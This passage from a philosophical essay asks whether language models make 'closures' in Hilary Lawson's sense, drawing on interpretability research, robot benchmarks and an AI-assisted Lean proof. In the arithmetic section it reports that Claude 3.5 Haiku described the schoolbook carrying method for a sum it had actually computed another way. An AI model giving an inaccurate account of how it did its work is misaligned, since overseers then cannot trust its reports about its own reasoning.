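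The essay also combines two claims about failure, that the generator does not detect its mistakes and that it does not feel them. Engineers can address the first, for instance by adding a second program that checks each picture for extra fingers and sends the bad ones back. The combined system would respond to failure and have a crude version of the self-observation that Hossenfelder hopes to quantify, but this would not give it anything like Lane's toothache. If lived openness means detecting failure, the machine lacks it because of how it was designed, and that may change. If it means feeling failure, the essayist has added a requirement that Lawson's definition of closure does little to support.

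The essay mentions a better candidate in passing when it says that an image generator has no survival at stake and no concern or orientation towards a world. Lawson connects closure with living things, which act for purposes of their own, whereas a generator's only evident purposes are those its makers and users gave it. This would explain why a bacterium qualifies and a generator may not, whether or not either feels anything. But even if all forms of life are closure machines, there could still be closure machines that are not alive.

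## Whether a language model makes closures of its own

Lawson has published no answer to this question, so this section applies his theory to current systems. A large language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and now often also trained on images and by trial and error on tasks. Lawson's main statement of the theory, *Closure: A Story of Everything*, came out long before such systems existed, but it does not exclude them. In the first chapter, he writes that closure "is not limited to human beings, or even animate beings". Elsewhere he says that closure enables a system, "whether biological or mechanical", to respond to what it has realised and so to achieve a particular outcome.

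Lawson therefore does not exclude machines for being machines, and when he says that all forms of life are closure machines, he cannot mean that only living things are. He gives no test for which mechanical systems qualify. The closest he comes is the first chapter's definition of closure as holding different things as the same in some respect, and so realising something that was not there before.

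### One banana, two readings

Suppose someone sends a language model a photograph of a shelf with a banana on it and asks how wide the shelf is. The model identifies the banana and proposes using it as a ruler. Bananas are often about 18 centimetres long and the shelf is about four bananas wide, so it must be a little over 70 centimetres.

On the first reading, people made every closure in this answer. They held certain curved yellow things as one kind of thing and called them bananas. They photographed them, wrote the captions and divided length into centimetres. They also came up with using a banana as a ruler, in the old internet joke "banana for scale", where people put a banana beside an object to show its size. In training, the model learned which of these marks and images go together, and its answer continues the pattern. For Lawson, a mark has no meaning until someone holds it as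 one with something else, and predicting the next mark does not obviously require that. On this reading, it is the user who holds the banana as a ruler when reading the answer.

On the second reading, the model makes closures and understands what it is looking at. No two photographs of bananas have the same pixels, so the model has to hold very different inputs as the same before it can give a useful answer. It then holds the part of the image showing the banana as a length, which leaves out taste and ripeness and makes an estimate possible. If the user adds that the banana is one of the short varieties sold for lunchboxes, the model lowers its estimate, so the answer depends on how it holds the banana. According to Hilary Lawson's website, meaning and understanding do not depend on reference in anyone's case, so a critic can't object that the model's word "banana" fails to refer to bananas.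 If understanding is the ability to hold things in ways that let one act, the model has some understanding.

The two readings agree about everything the model did, so a better answer about the shelf would not decide between them.

### Whether the model "only" recombines

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that language models understand language, though they do not use Lawson's theory. They would object to the word "only" in the claim that a model only recombines marks. Many sceptics describe how a model works, for example as a sophisticated autocomplete, and conclude that it is just that, which Cappelen and Dever call a fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player, and a van Gogh painting is still a treasure even though it is pigment suspended in oil.

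A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has explained the model's understanding rather than disproved it. If it leaves understanding out, the sceptic has simply assumed that the model doesn't understand.

Their own argument starts from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. From these, and from assumptions about how mental states depend on one another, they conclude that the model is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

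*From "Openness" to Image*, the essay on image generators, suggests a reply to their book, though it was not written as one. If much of what we take for meaning is only stable form, as the essayist argues, the model would give the same fluent answer about France whether or not it understood the question. Lawson's theory supports a more precise version of this reply, though he has not made it himself. "ChatGPT understands the question" is a way for an observer to hold the exchange, much as someone holds a pattern of dots as a face. Holding it this way may be useful, but it leaves open whether the model has made any closure.

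However, this reply applies equally to people. When a stranger gives directions to the station, the listener also holds some sounds as the words of someone who understands. A critic who doubts the machine but not the stranger has to name something that the stranger has and the machine lacks.

### Inherited marks

Lawson's account of human language reduces one possible difference between people and language models, that people have a source of meaning besides other people's words. He writes in the book that the patterns of closure in language "are themselves the outcome of countless individual closures", made over time by people in a culture. He also denies that we have "a hot line to openness" to supply independent information. A child who learns the word "banana" adopts a way of dividing up the world that strangers worked out long before. If inherited marks prevented a model from making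 closures, they would prevent the child too.

But the child has more than marks. Lawson names two constraints on the closures that people can adopt: the legacy of earlier closures held in language, and our physiology. A model trained only on text has that legacy but nothing like a physiology. Adding images narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because people chose what to photograph and how to caption it. A child who squashes a banana, smells it and then slips on the skin learns things that nobody selected to teach her, and has sensory closures with which to hold the word "banana" as one.

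That is a real difference in how the child learns, but it may not be one of kind. On Lawson's account, only the first layer of closure starts from openness, and each later layer realises new material from existing material. A model that started entirely from human material could therefore still make closures if it realised something new from that material.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) provides some evidence from inside a model. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal steps by which the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers. When they asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same internal features became active each time, including ones for smallness and for opposites, and the model then answered in the language of the question. This looks like holding different marks as the same.

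Their work on arithmetic is stronger evidence. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it gave the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned that explanation from people's writing, but had developed a different method in training. Nobody taught it to group numbers this way, so the grouping is a good candidate for a category of the model's own.

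These results are evidence against the claim that a model has only the categories people have already put into words. They do not show that it holds anything *as* anything. A sieve treats all pebbles below a certain size alike, but nobody thinks it holds them as small. Lawson's definition does not explain what holding things as the same adds to treating them alike, and more detailed tracing will not settle that. Cappelen and Dever, despite their confidence in machine understanding, also argue that this kind of research can't help us discover a model's mental states. Lawson's theory adds a further complication, because the researchers themselves make a closure when they hold certain patterns in a mass of numbers as a "feature" for smallness.

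### Acting through a closure

We can use Lawson's account of intervention to distinguish the model from the sieve. He compares living things with a stone falling down a hillside. We can say that the stone intervenes in openness, since it knocks other things about, but only passively. (When we speak of "the stone", we have already held part of openness as a thing.) A system that makes closures, by contrast, responds on the basis of what it has realised.

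So the useful question is whether a system's actions depend on what it has held something as. In the conversation about the shelf, any action is left to the user. Robots are a better test, because a robot moves things in response to the model's output.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports such a test. The firm gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, and set them ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and the next best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in 43.

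GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at the abacus task, which was to add a given number to the one already showing. To do this reliably, a system has to treat the beads as a number and move them to show the sum. A stone might knock an abacus into the right position once, but not ten times out of ten in rooms it had never been in.

Household chores went much worse. Across all the models tested, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Another simulated contest, RoboColiseum, produced a more revealing failure. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a model correctly recognised a pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers added an instruction to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

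This is some of the best evidence for the first reading. The model could apply the word "pot" but did not treat the pot as something to pick up by the handles until a person told it to. In Lawson's terms, it had the mark without the closure that makes the mark useful. A defender of the second reading can answer that the instruction was only a few words long, so the model must have been able to find the handles and work out what to do with them. People also need to be told to hold a pot by the handle, usually just once and when they are very young.

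It is also hard to say which part of a robot makes the closure. In *HomeBody* (2026), Huh, Gu and colleagues at Stanford connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a real humanoid in a kitchen the system had not seen before. The robot collected coffee bags, threw away cartons that had gone bad and fetched medicine that was out of view at the start. The model decided where to go and what to pick up, and changed its next decision when an action failed, but it relied on a ready-made library of skills for walking and grasping. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly and did much better when they supervised a pretrained controller. This division of labour does not disqualify the model, because people also pick up a cup without deciding what each muscle should do, and we do not conclude from this that the spinal cord made the closure.

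The robots show that a model's actions can depend on what it has held things as, at least in some tasks, so the model is quite unlike the stone. They don't show that it has purposes of its own. The testers wanted the abacus to show the right sum, whereas a bacterium that swims towards sugar does so for itself. Lawson writes of intervening "to a purpose" without saying where the purpose must come from. These models intervene if the purpose can come from someone else. But if it must be the system's own, even a robot that loaded every dish would not be intervening, and the theory would have to explain what makes a purpose one's own. An employee who loads a dishwasher because the manager asked seems to be intervening, but the employee has other purposes too, and it is not clear how far the intervention depends on them.

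### Failure and new closures

People look for new closures when old ones fail, but according to the essay on image generators, machines do not encounter failure. That may be true of a program that produces one picture and stops, but it is not true of a language model whose work something else can reject.

The clearest cases come from mathematics. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It rejects any step that does not follow from the earlier ones, and the author then has to find another way through. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, and Lean's community certified it the next day (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis,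 checked in Lean*). Alpöge's announcement does not list the steps that Lean rejected, but in a proof of that length there must have been a great many.

Repairing a rejected step might need nothing new, but the announcement quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an example of something that did. The mathematician Sergei Stepanov had earlier settled a similar problem in a different setting. His argument relied on multiplicity, roughly the number of times an equation has the same solution, and anything comparable is hard to find among the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another, so that each lift mimicked multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of length the square root of X for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected that line alone to make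 other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Using a theta lift as a stand-in for multiplicity holds one thing as another, which is how Lawson describes formal linguistic closure. Alpöge shares the credit because he chose the approach and steered the work towards the right analogy. By his account, Claude far outpaced him only near the end, but he attributes the length of the chain to Claude.

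Lawson counts new combinations of old marks as closures when people make them. A defender of the first reading will point out that the ingredients of this argument came from people. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from *Quanta Magazine*, said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But human proofs draw on earlier mathematics too. If combining 50 years of mathematics into something nobody had thought of does not count as a closure, it is hard to see what a human mathematician does that would.

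The proof is also a problem for the idea that closure happens only when a person reads the output. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that no human has read the 17 million lines through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". So no reader has yet held the whole proof as one thing. Either something other than a person has done so, or there are so far only marks that a checker accepts, and the closure will come when mathematicians work out a version they can follow. The second option is not absurd, since checking the proof in Lean establishes that it is correct without explaining it. But it means that a system can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics without closing anything, which makes closure look less important to successful action than Lawson supposes.

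Models do less well on work that no proof checker can judge. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which the tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the leading models scored 65% on average. These results don't show whether the models noticed that their work fell short.

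Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a more direct test of invention, also from Epoch. They asked models to find a new training technique that would match one in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement. A lack of feedback doesn't easily explain this result, because the models could run experiments and see the scores, though they had nothing like Lean to show them which step was wrong.

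Models sometimes catch their own mistakes. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents, most of them running on Claude models, wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. They could check their results by running code. Maier concluded that the agents were good at finding mistakes but produced few new ideas.

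Failure can lead to a new closure only if some record of the failed attempt remains, and that depends partly on ordinary parts of the system. In the RoboColiseum tests, GPT-6 Astra put blocks into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its previous actions, but in only two without one. In the two failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same attempt to place it.

Together, these results are enough to reject the claim that AI never encounters failure, but they suggest that models are usually better at repairing a closure than at finding a new one. Cappelen and Dever would warn against concluding that the models understand nothing, because children make things up and adults remember events that never happened, yet nobody infers that they have no minds. This argument seems right, but it is also a reason not to treat the Riemann proof as evidence of a rich mental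 life. Lawson does not say whether a system must discover a failure for itself or can learn of it from a proof checker. People often learn of their failures from others, like the child whom adults correct for calling a tree a swing.

The photograph of the shelf could help to separate these cases. Suppose it also shows an ordinary door and, judging by the door, the shelf must be well over a metre wide. A model that stopped using the banana as its measure and used the door instead, without prompting, would itself have found the failure and replaced the closure. A model that switched only after the user complained would give weaker evidence of this. Defenders of the first reading could still say that the model had learned to double-check from people who double-check their measurements. If they explain every possible success this way, no test of a model could count against their reading, and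 they need to say what a person does in measuring the shelf that the model has not done.
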